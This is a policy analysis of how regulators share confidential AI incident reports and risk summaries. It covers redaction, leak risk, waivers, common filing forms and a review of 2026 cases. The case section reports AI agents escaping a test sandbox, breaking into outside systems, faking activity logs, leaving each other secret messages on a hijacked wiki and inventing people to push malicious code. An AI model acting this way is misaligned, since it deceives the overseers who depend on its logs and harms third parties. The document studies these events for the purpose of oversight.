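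Some AI companies now let outsiders look at their records in place. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, now have "employee-like access" at the company. Anthropic says it gave this access because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, some of which would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. This kind of access is slow. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one METR assessment drew on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and researchers, during which the company could decline individual requests. An authority could read one incident report in an afternoon, but checking a company's whole account of its internal models would take several experts months.

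Joint testing is the only form in which an authority examines the model itself. The American and British institutes have done this with released and soon-to-be-released models. In the example, a test could show whether the research model still hides its traffic under certain conditions, but not why the developer's engineers missed it in February. Partners who use the same methods may also miss the same problems. Thurnherr calls this a research "monoculture" and suggests some duplication is worth keeping.

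A bare alert is most useful when the holder cannot lawfully send the document. Every large frontier developer in California must summarise its assessments of internal-use risk, so telling CAISI that such summaries exist reveals nothing confidential. But telling CAISI to ask one company for its March summary implies that something in it is worth reading, so Cal OES should treat such a pointed alert as a partial disclosure. The alert may also achieve nothing, because CAISI cannot compel the company to answer.

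### What a shortened version can lose

Anthropic's reports on its own models provide the best public evidence of what gets left out, because METR has read confidential versions of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has more than 65 pages on misalignment, here meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. They include an appendix on how the company monitors internal use and the limitations of that monitoring. A quarterly summary for a state office would have to omit almost all of this.

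For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of that report. They tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

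The withheld examples did not change the overall verdict, so an authority that only wanted to know whether July's models were about to cause a disaster could have relied on the public version. But that version would have misled an authority that expected the company's monitoring to contain the next, more capable model, because the low risk depended on a limitation of July's models that the next one might not have. A receiving authority therefore needs the reasons for a conclusion at least as much as the conclusion itself.

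The review is limited evidence. It was fairly lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Outsiders still cannot see the examples, so they have to take METR's word that the monitoring was weaker.

A second case shows how a summary can lose uncertainty. In the public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence fairly reported the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the company was safely below two. METR's *Review of the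 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Redactions were much heavier in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and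 wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

Giving the public only a summary is reasonable, but an authority that has to act on the finding needs more. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that if evaluators publish only a high-level judgement, outsiders can hardly tell whether they investigated well. The same problem arises when an official at Cal OES writes a one-page summary for CAISI. Even if the official is honest, CAISI cannot tell whether they read the report carefully.

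Summaries also contain ordinary mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The survey was small, so each answer had more effect on the totals. An authority that receives only the totals can rarely catch this kind of error.

A short statement attached to the redacted copy would prevent some of the harm. METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended heavily on what Anthropic removed. For its assessment of AI acceleration, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, includes a one-sentence statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing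 important to the conclusions. Cal OES could likewise list the kinds of passage it cut and state whether any of them would change a reader's view of the risk, so that CAISI knows when to ask for a secure room.

### Sorting the contents by sensitivity

In Thurnherr's framework for the American and British institutes, officials sort information before choosing the form in which to share it. They start with information that would be useful to share because it builds trust, agreement or technical capacity among AI safety institutes. They then ask whether it is proprietary or otherwise sensitive, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities research or increase national security risks. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information with the international network by default. If either is yes, the institute should withhold it from the network for now, though it might still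 share it with a trusted ally. If the answers are unclear, the institute should decide case by case.

| Thurnherr's category | Her examples | Matching parts of an internal-use risk summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share by default | Standards for evaluation and risk management, incident definitions, testing software, lessons about running an institute | How the company defines and grades catastrophic risk |
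| Decide case by case | Preliminary research, detailed test methods, risk estimates, capability forecasts, test results shared after a model's deployment | The overall estimate of risk and forecasts about the next model |
| Withhold by default | Test results shared before deployment, access to unreleased models, proprietary model information, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Results for an unreleased model, weaknesses in monitoring, training methods |

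The reasons for these categories are persuasive. Detailed test methods help other institutes, but the techniques used to draw out a model's dangerous abilities could also help someone misuse it. Leaked results could lead rivals to research they had not thought promising. A detailed report of a cyber incident at an AI company could help someone steal a model in the future.

An internal-use risk summary contains material from all three categories, so an official who labels the document as a whole would withhold all of it. Sorting it by passage works better. If the law allowed the transfer, Cal OES could send CAISI the definitions unchanged and the risk estimate with its range and reasons. CAISI staff could use a secure room to read about the weaknesses in monitoring, and Cal OES could leave out the training methods. Thurnherr recommends splitting her categories more finely.

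The framework works less well for models that a company uses only internally. It treats test results as less sensitive once the developer deploys the model externally, so an internal model's results would stay in the "withhold" category indefinitely, even after the company had stopped using the model and a newer one had made its abilities unremarkable. For internal models, an official could use another event in place of deployment, such as the end of internal use or the release of a comparable model, and review the label at least once a year.

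Thurnherr also gives great weight to the risk that companies will stop cooperating. CAISI and UK AISI do face this risk. It is less of a concern for Cal OES because the law requires developers to send it their summaries, and Thurnherr acknowledges that her answer would change if agencies could compel companies to cooperate.

The framework's biggest gap is urgency. It lists trust, consensus and capacity as the benefits of sharing, but omits the chance that the receiving authority could stop someone from getting hurt. A report on the February break-in would fall under "withhold by default", although the German authority might need it to protect other firms. Thurnherr allows for sharing a less detailed version, and an alert about the technique would fit that exception. But an official should check for imminent harm before assigning a report to any category.

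### The security case for fewer copies

Each new holder of a report is another target for attackers, and nobody can recall a report once it leaks. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and ran up charges on its account. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but considers both incidents near misses. A small public office that collects AI companies' secrets would attract similar attackers.

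The risk of a leak grows with the number of holders. If each holder independently has a 2% chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance that at least one of five holders leaks it that year is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. With ten holders, it is about 18.3%. The 2% is only an illustration, but even a much lower figure would be uncomfortable for a description of how a model escapes containment.

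Keeping a report longer raises the risk of a leak, just as sharing it with more authorities does. If five authorities keep the report for three years, the chance of a leak rises to about 26%. One authority that keeps it for five years runs the same 9.6% risk as five that delete it after one year. Receiving authorities can often delete their copies early because the developer must keep its own records. According to CSIS, American frontier AI laws and bills generally require developers to keep compliance documents for the life of the model plus five years, and the EU AI Act requires ten years.

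The usual reply to the security argument against sharing is that recipients need not all get the same version. Suppose that a leak of the full report would do 100 units of harm and a leak of a redacted version only 5. If five authorities hold the full report, the expected harm is 9.6 units a year. If one holds the full report and the other four hold the redacted version, it falls to about 2.4. Most of the remaining harm comes from the full copy, so its holder's security deserves the most attention. This is a strong argument for redacting reports and giving recipients different levels of access, provided that the editor correctly identifies the dangerous passages.

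The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the five holders' risks are independent. If each holder's own risk is 2%, no connection between them can push the chance of at least one leak above 10%, and it would be only 2% if they always leaked together. But connections can also raise each holder's own risk and let one break-in expose all five copies. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that friendly hackers testing security got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in third-party software. OpenAI relies on Slack too. If five authorities stored a report with one supplier, and that supplier had a separate 3% chance of a breach exposing every copy, the total risk would rise from 9.6% to about 12.3%. A contractor who advises two authorities, or an official who forwards the file from a personal account, creates the same kind of link.

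Holders also differ in how well they protect documents. If four holders each have a 2% risk of leaking a report and a fifth has a 10% risk, the total risk of a leak is about 17%, nearly as high as with ten holders at 2% each. An official deciding whether to add a fifth recipient should therefore look most closely at the recipient with the weakest protection, and offer it a summary or access in a secure room instead of a copy.

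The calculation doesn't include the benefits of sharing. A 2% chance of leaking a redacted report is easy to justify if the recipient can prevent another break-in, but hard to justify if the recipient has no power or expertise to use the report and only wants to stay informed.

### Consent on the merger model

Competition authorities have had the same problem for decades. When two large companies merge, authorities in several countries may investigate, and each has confidential filings that the others would like to see. The US law that requires companies to notify the government of large mergers also makes the filings confidential. In 1985, two federal appeals courts held that the Federal Trade Commission could not share them even with state attorneys general. Authorities therefore ask the merging companies to waive confidentiality.

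In 2013, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice published a standard confidentiality waiver for use with foreign authorities. The company names the investigation and the foreign authority, and waives confidentiality only so that the US agency can share the company's information with that authority. The information remains protected from disclosure to anyone else. The waiver covers both the company's documents and the agency's own analysis of them. It also protects material that is legally privileged in the United States but that the company may have had to hand over abroad. Companies usually sign a matching waiver with the foreign authority so that it can share information with the US agency too.

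Most of these terms would suit frontier AI. Including the agency's analysis would be especially useful to CAISI, because its agreements with developers may treat its test scores as the company's information. A waiver for the research model should also state whether it covers later versions of the incident report and what the recipient may use them for. It should list the most dangerous passages as exclusions and expire on a fixed date, after which the authorities would have to request a new one.

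However, AI developers have much less incentive than merging companies to sign a waiver. Merging companies generally cannot complete a large deal until the main authorities have cleared it, so delay costs them money. If a waiver lets two authorities agree on one remedy, the companies also avoid conflicting orders. A developer that uses a model internally is not waiting for permission and loses nothing if the authorities take six months to exchange information.

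A developer might still agree to sharing so that it doesn't have to answer the same questions four times, or because it would rather have CAISI explain a technical report to the AI Office than have the Office interpret it alone. Thurnherr similarly argues that companies benefit when institutes share their methods and stop making conflicting demands. A company already embarrassed by a break-in may also want to be seen cooperating.

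A company also has good reasons to refuse to sign a consent to share its reports with the EU's AI Office. The office can fine the company, and could use a document written for friendly testers in Maryland as evidence against it. Signing might look like an admission that the AI Act covers a model the company considers exempt. Sharing would also reveal inconsistencies between the company's reports. The company has reason to fear helping competitors too, because a report on how AI speeds up research is also a guide to doing so.

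An authority can answer some of these objections by limiting the waiver to facts about safety and agreeing not to treat it as a concession about the law. It should also promise, as competition authorities do, that a refusal will not count against the company. Otherwise, the company's consent would mean little, because the authority can fine it.

### Filing the same report with several authorities

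Legislators can avoid the need for consent by requiring companies to file with a second agency from the start. Washington and Colorado did this for mergers in 2025. A company that has its principal place of business in either state and notifies the federal government of a merger must send the state's attorney general a copy at the same time. The attorney general must keep the copy confidential but may share it with counterparts in states that have equivalent laws. Without changing federal law, this solves the problem the appeals courts identified in 1985.

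California, New York, Illinois and the EU define frontier AI incidents differently and set different deadlines, which is the main obstacle to a single filing. Agreeing on one definition would take years, but a common form doesn't need one, because the developer can describe the event once and mark which legal tests it believes the event meets.

Medicines regulators use a similar design. Since the early 2000s, companies have applied for approval in the United States, Europe and Japan with a Common Technical Document. One of its five modules varies by region to meet administrative requirements, and the other four are the same everywhere. A form for AI incidents could have a shared core and restricted annexes.

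| Part of the form | Contents | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core | Reference number, dates of the event and its discovery, whether it involved internal use, a plain description, a contact person | Every authority with which the developer files |
| Legal tests | Which definitions the event meets in the developer's view, and why | The same authorities |
| Technical annex | Root cause, inputs that led to the incident, safeguards that failed | The AI Office, and others that need it for a specific task |
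| Victim annex | Who suffered the harm and where | The AI Office and authorities in the victim's country |
| Security annex | Faults the developer has not yet fixed | Named readers, preferably in a secure room |

In the example, the developer discovered the break-in on 10 February. If it sent the core to every authority by 13 February, it would meet the EU's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach, California's 15-day deadline and, if the model operated there too, New York's 72-hour deadline. The technical annex could follow in a later update. California and New York would still require a report within 24 hours if there were a threat to life, so the core has to be short enough to complete overnight.

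Some developers will object because the earliest version will contain mistakes and California would receive it twelve days sooner than its law requires. But they would write one account instead of three or four and would be less likely to contradict themselves. Each version should have a number and a date, so that an authority that still has the 13 February text knows that others are reading a later one.

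The reference number may be the most useful item on the form. If the developer gave it to the German engineering firm, and the firm quoted it to the data-protection authority, officials in Sacramento and Germany could tell they were working on the same event without exchanging any confidential text.

Companies would like the section on legal tests less. The AI Office would see that the developer had told California that the altered log demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, while telling Brussels that the AI Act did not apply. Both statements could be correct, because the two laws set different tests. Under the Commission's existing template, filing is not an admission of wrongdoing. The form should therefore include that principle and add that filing is not an admission that the law applies.

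Voluntary filing also risks public disclosure, because California's exemption from public-records requests may not cover a report on an event outside the state's definition. Until Cal OES settles this, a developer should send the form only if it believes the law requires a report or if the recipient has confirmed in writing that it can keep the form confidential. A designation under California's federal-equivalence clause could also mean that the state no longer receives its own copy, unless the federal form lists Cal OES as a recipient.

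Much of this could happen without new legislation, because each authority can accept a form that contains at least what its own law requires. California is the natural place to start. Ziosi and her co-authors expect the state's early choices, including how it triages incident information, to shape its management of AI risks for years, and New York and Illinois have already modelled their laws on California's SB 53. Reporting duties in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027, so developers will probably file their first reports in those two states before any common form exists.

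A common form for the quarterly summaries should be easier to agree on, since the three states ask for nearly the same thing and the EU has no equivalent. A developer could send all three the same document on the same day, and the AI Office could ask for a copy. The form should require the central figure and range for each risk estimate, at least a count of the cases in which monitoring failed, and a list of what the developer left out.

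## What authorities learned, and when, in the cases of 2026

The February break-in is invented, but AI models did break into several organisations' systems in 2026, and news reports and official statements show roughly when authorities heard about it. Nine cases have enough of a public record to compare. In six, models did something their developers or testers had not authorised. Two are disputes over a public body's access to a model, and one concerns weaknesses in cryptography that two companies reported to the US government.

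### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find the test's answers. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. This makes the case the closest real counterpart to the German break-in.

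Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to know of the intrusion, but it did not know who had attacked it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

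Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity much earlier, in May. It is hard to say how OpenAI should have interpreted that activity, because the outside investigators it gave access to could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated the incident or fixed the problem.

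A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the AI Office about their incidents before the incidents became public, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI therefore probably told the office about the break-in before 21 July. The AI Office could not yet enforce the duty to report, so OpenAI would have faced little immediate risk of a fine if it had stayed silent.

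California had no such report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, so it may have informally told a California agency. The state's Attorney General has since announced an investigation.

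Snow's conclusion is debatable. According to Mission Local, the investigators found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That resembles the kind of behavior SB 53 covers, in which a model deceives its developer. KQED describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation measured hacking and was not designed to elicit deception. Cal OES may instead have decided that the faked logs did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer in the example faces the same question about its altered log, and the office's answer in August suggests that a company could expect little trouble if it decided not to file.

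Of the six incidents, a confidentiality rule could most easily have mattered in this one. By August the AI Office had OpenAI's account, while California, where OpenAI is based, had no mandatory report. The AI Office could not have shared that account with California without a confidentiality arrangement. But there is no sign that California asked for it, and the state's Attorney General can demand documents from the company.

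### The AI Office's requests for information

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their incidents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, who relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

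It is unclear when OpenAI and Anthropic received these requests. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests by 26 August. The Commission did not name them. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen said that some providers did not get one because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking to the Commission since July, so they may have been left until a later round. This is weak evidence either way, because Nemko is a consultancy summarising an interview.

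The August requests dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. These subjects are broader than any one incident and include much of what a regulator would want to know about a model used only inside a company.

A formal request puts more pressure on the company than an invitation to explain itself, because the Commission can fine a provider for supplying incomplete information. The AI Office learned from the early notices that something had happened, and then needed its new powers to find out more. There is no public sign that either company withheld the missing material by claiming trade secrecy, though the documents are confidential.

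The AI Office may have shared some of this material with the EU's Scientific Panel. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. All panel members had signed declarations of confidentiality, which would have made it easier for the AI Office to show them details. The Commission has not said whether the office did so.

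### The German wiki and RubyGems

In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other. They left about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web. Outside researchers made the case public in late August, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. By then the company's leadership had known for weeks, possibly since before the researchers did.

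Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. The Next Web and Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki and it stayed secret for weeks* (2026) both say that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a formal incident report on the wiki, but that he would not say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki. All three outlets seem to draw on the same remarks by Regnier, so at least one of them may have misunderstood which incident he was discussing. The AI Office knew about the wiki incident by 7 September, but it may have learned of it from the news.

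Even if OpenAI did file a report, the missing date matters. A report sent in June would have given the AI Office a chance to ask about the agents before the Hugging Face break-in. By September, a report would have added little to what journalists had already published.

A report was more clearly missing in the case of RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers said on 11 September that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and said it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a vulnerability. The Commission still had no formal report by 18 September.

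Whether OpenAI broke the rules probably depends on which account of the agents is right. If they only fetched public information, it is hard to see a serious incident. If they tried to break in, OpenAI had a much stronger reason to report, although a failed attempt might still not count as "serious". Euractiv points out that the one incident OpenAI clearly did report was its gravest, and infers that the company may be interpreting the duty to report narrowly. That is plausible, but the sample is small. On 16 September, OpenAI published a new internal framework intended to speed up its reporting, along with further examples of models taking unexpected actions.

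Secrecy between authorities did not delay the news in either case. The AI Office had nothing to pass on until it heard from OpenAI or read the researchers' findings. Requiring developers to report incidents works badly when the developer has not noticed the incident or does not consider it serious. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an 18 September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to the company that runs it. The owner of a hijacked website could then report the right company to an authority without waiting for researchers to work out who ran the agents.

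### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI also discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that the company waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. The breach was public by 23 September.

OpenAI apologised and said it had delayed because it wanted to finish its internal investigation. It admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company can send a few lines on the first day and add the cause later, as the EU Code already expects of its signatories. Nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that a confidentiality rule prevented earlier sharing.

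Sending the email to a general inbox was a separate mistake, because it could wait some time there before anyone who understood it opened it. The Australian AI Safety Institute could have assessed the message, but it had not heard of the breach and so could not warn its British partner. Governments can reduce this problem cheaply by publishing one monitored address for AI incidents.

Fischer and Presta treat the case as evidence of a gap in regulation, since companies largely decide for themselves how and when to report a breakout. They give a similar example from Google, whose Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. It is unclear when Google told any authority, so the count below leaves out this case and, for the same reason, an incident at Meta.

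### An incident that an authority discovered itself

UK AISI was the first to know about its own incident and was partly responsible for it. During a hacking test between 25 and 28 July, AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

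The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. Before publishing its account, the institute informed GitHub, where the agents had acted. It also contacted other affected parties and has been investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its public account does not mention notifying CAISI, the AI Office or any other foreign authority, so they may have learned of the incident privately or only from the published account.

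The reporting laws were not written for this situation. SB 53 and the AI Act both place the duty to report on developers, but here a government institute was running the models, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The developers learned what had happened from the institute, so if either developer had reported the incident to Cal OES or the AI Office, it would have been passing on a British authority's findings.

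UK AISI publicly named both companies' models and described what they did, so either its agreements with the companies allowed this or the companies consented. Outsiders cannot read the agreements, but this is modest but useful evidence about their terms. The terms did not stop the institute from telling the public about serious misbehaviour, which suggests that they would not have stopped it from giving CAISI the same facts, though they might have restricted sharing the technical details.

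### The EU's wait for Mythos 5

The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos models was about access to the models rather than to reports about them. It still affected what authorities knew, because an authority that cannot test a model has to rely on the developer's description or on someone else's results.

| Date in 2026 | UK AISI | EU bodies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | Publishes its evaluation of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities | No access |
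| Spring | | Anthropic declines a meeting about Mythos with ENISA and members of the European Parliament |
| About June | | Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos; selected partners receive Mythos 5 |
| 25–28 July | Is testing Mythos 5 when its incident occurs | ENISA is still waiting |
| 10 September | Has reportedly missed the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 | The Commission confirms that ENISA has Mythos 5 and is testing it |

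The British evaluation appears in UK AISI's list of its work. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic reportedly declined the spring meeting because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model at about the same time. Pisonero Hernández reports Anthropic's offer to ENISA in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA eventually got access.

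Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) measures the delay from the release to selected partners in June. The gap between Britain and the EU is harder to measure. Counting from Mythos Preview in April would exaggerate it, because that was an earlier model. UK AISI had Mythos 5 by 25 July, so ENISA got the same model at least six and a half weeks later.

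UK AISI got the model sooner even though it cannot compel a developer to provide anything, so legal powers do not explain the difference. The Commission said in spring that it would make sure it received Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August. When it got access, it credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention an order. UK AISI's work with Anthropic since 2024 probably mattered more than legal powers. The US export controls of June may also have delayed ENISA's access. British access was also fragile, as the interruption in September showed.

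None of this depended on a rule about confidential reports. But UK AISI had results on Mythos Preview while the EU had no access, and sharing its unpublished results could have reduced the EU's disadvantage. It is not publicly known whether anyone proposed this. UK AISI does share work when a developer's secrets are less of an obstacle. In July, for example, it and CAISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

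### The cryptographic weaknesses

In the last case, OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages, and reported them to the US government. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency.

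The companies answered on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. In their view, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

Restricting access is sensible while a weakness has no fix, because the details would help an attacker immediately. But it can also delay other governments, which protect their systems with much the same cryptography and may need time to replace it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.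 If she is right, an ally that is told late may have less time to prepare than the attackers do.

It is unclear whether any British or European authority has the details. Of the nine cases, this is the one where information was most likely withheld on purpose, but the companies imposed the restriction for security reasons. There is no evidence that a confidentiality law stopped an authority from sharing findings it wanted to share. The case also differs from the others because the findings describe flaws in other people's systems, which the models could discover without misbehaving.

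### Sorting the causes

Each case appears once in the table, under the main reason why an authority with an obvious interest received no information, received it late or received less than it needed. Where authorities had different experiences, the table names the authority that the entry describes.

| Main cause | Cases | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No clear duty to report | Medicare portal | 1 |
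| Threshold not met | Hugging Face, Anthropic's three break-ins and the German wiki, all in California | 3 |
| Duty possibly not performed | RubyGems, in the EU | 1 |
| Access delayed or not granted | Mythos 5 for ENISA; new models for UK AISI in September | 2 |
| Transfer barred or information withheld | Cryptographic weaknesses | 1 at most |
| No known obstacle | UK AISI's own incident | 1 |

Hugging Face is the only case in which Cal OES has publicly confirmed that SB 53's threshold was not met. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the other two cases either, which fits the law's text, since nobody died or was injured.

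Some of these cases could be classified differently. If Euractiv is right about the German wiki, that case also belongs with RubyGems as a possible failure to report in the EU. Anyone who thinks the faked logs at Hugging Face met California's definition would reclassify that case too. The September interruption could count as a second case of withholding, because one government asked companies to keep models from another's testers, but the request concerned models and not reports about them.

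The public record shows no case in which a confidentiality rule stopped an authority from passing on a report it wanted to share. Most of the failures came earlier, when a developer decided whether to tell anyone and what to include. California received no mandatory report on Hugging Face, so its transfer clause and need-to-know rule had no report to apply to.

GovAI's recommendations address the same early stage. It recommends that developers report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. None of its seven recommendations covers transfers between authorities, although one would require that developers' lessons be shared with the rest of the industry. The first two would also give governments more confidential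 reports, so transfer rules would matter more often.

### Why refused transfers would not show up

An official who is refused a report by another authority has little reason to announce it, and the authority that refused has even less. An outsider would therefore count zero blocked transfers whether confidentiality rules never blocked one or did so every month. Successful transfers are just as hard to see. For example, the AI Office may have sent a German authority everything it had on the wiki, and Cal OES may have briefed federal agencies about Hugging Face over the phone.

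The incidents are also an unusual sample. The Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's break-ins and UK AISI's incident all happened during tests, when staff had set models a hacking task and had some reason to watch them. None of the nine clearly arose from routine internal use, such as a model writing its developer's code every day. Most became public because a victim, a researcher or a tester outside the developer noticed something. If a model deceived its developer without touching anyone else's systems, no outsider would see it happen, and the model's risk summary might be the only document about it to reach a government.

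The largest gap concerns California's internal-use risk summaries. A large developer on the default schedule should have sent about three by December if it had made any assessments to summarise. No public record appears to show how many Cal OES received, who read them, or whether another agency asked for one. Cal OES's reporting portal page gives no figures, and the summaries are exempt from the Public Records Act, so outsiders cannot obtain them. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

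The state's first annual report may not help, because the law requires it to cover incidents but not assessments of internal use. Cal OES could supply much of the missing information by adding how many risk summaries it received, how many requests for them came from other agencies, and how many of those requests it refused.
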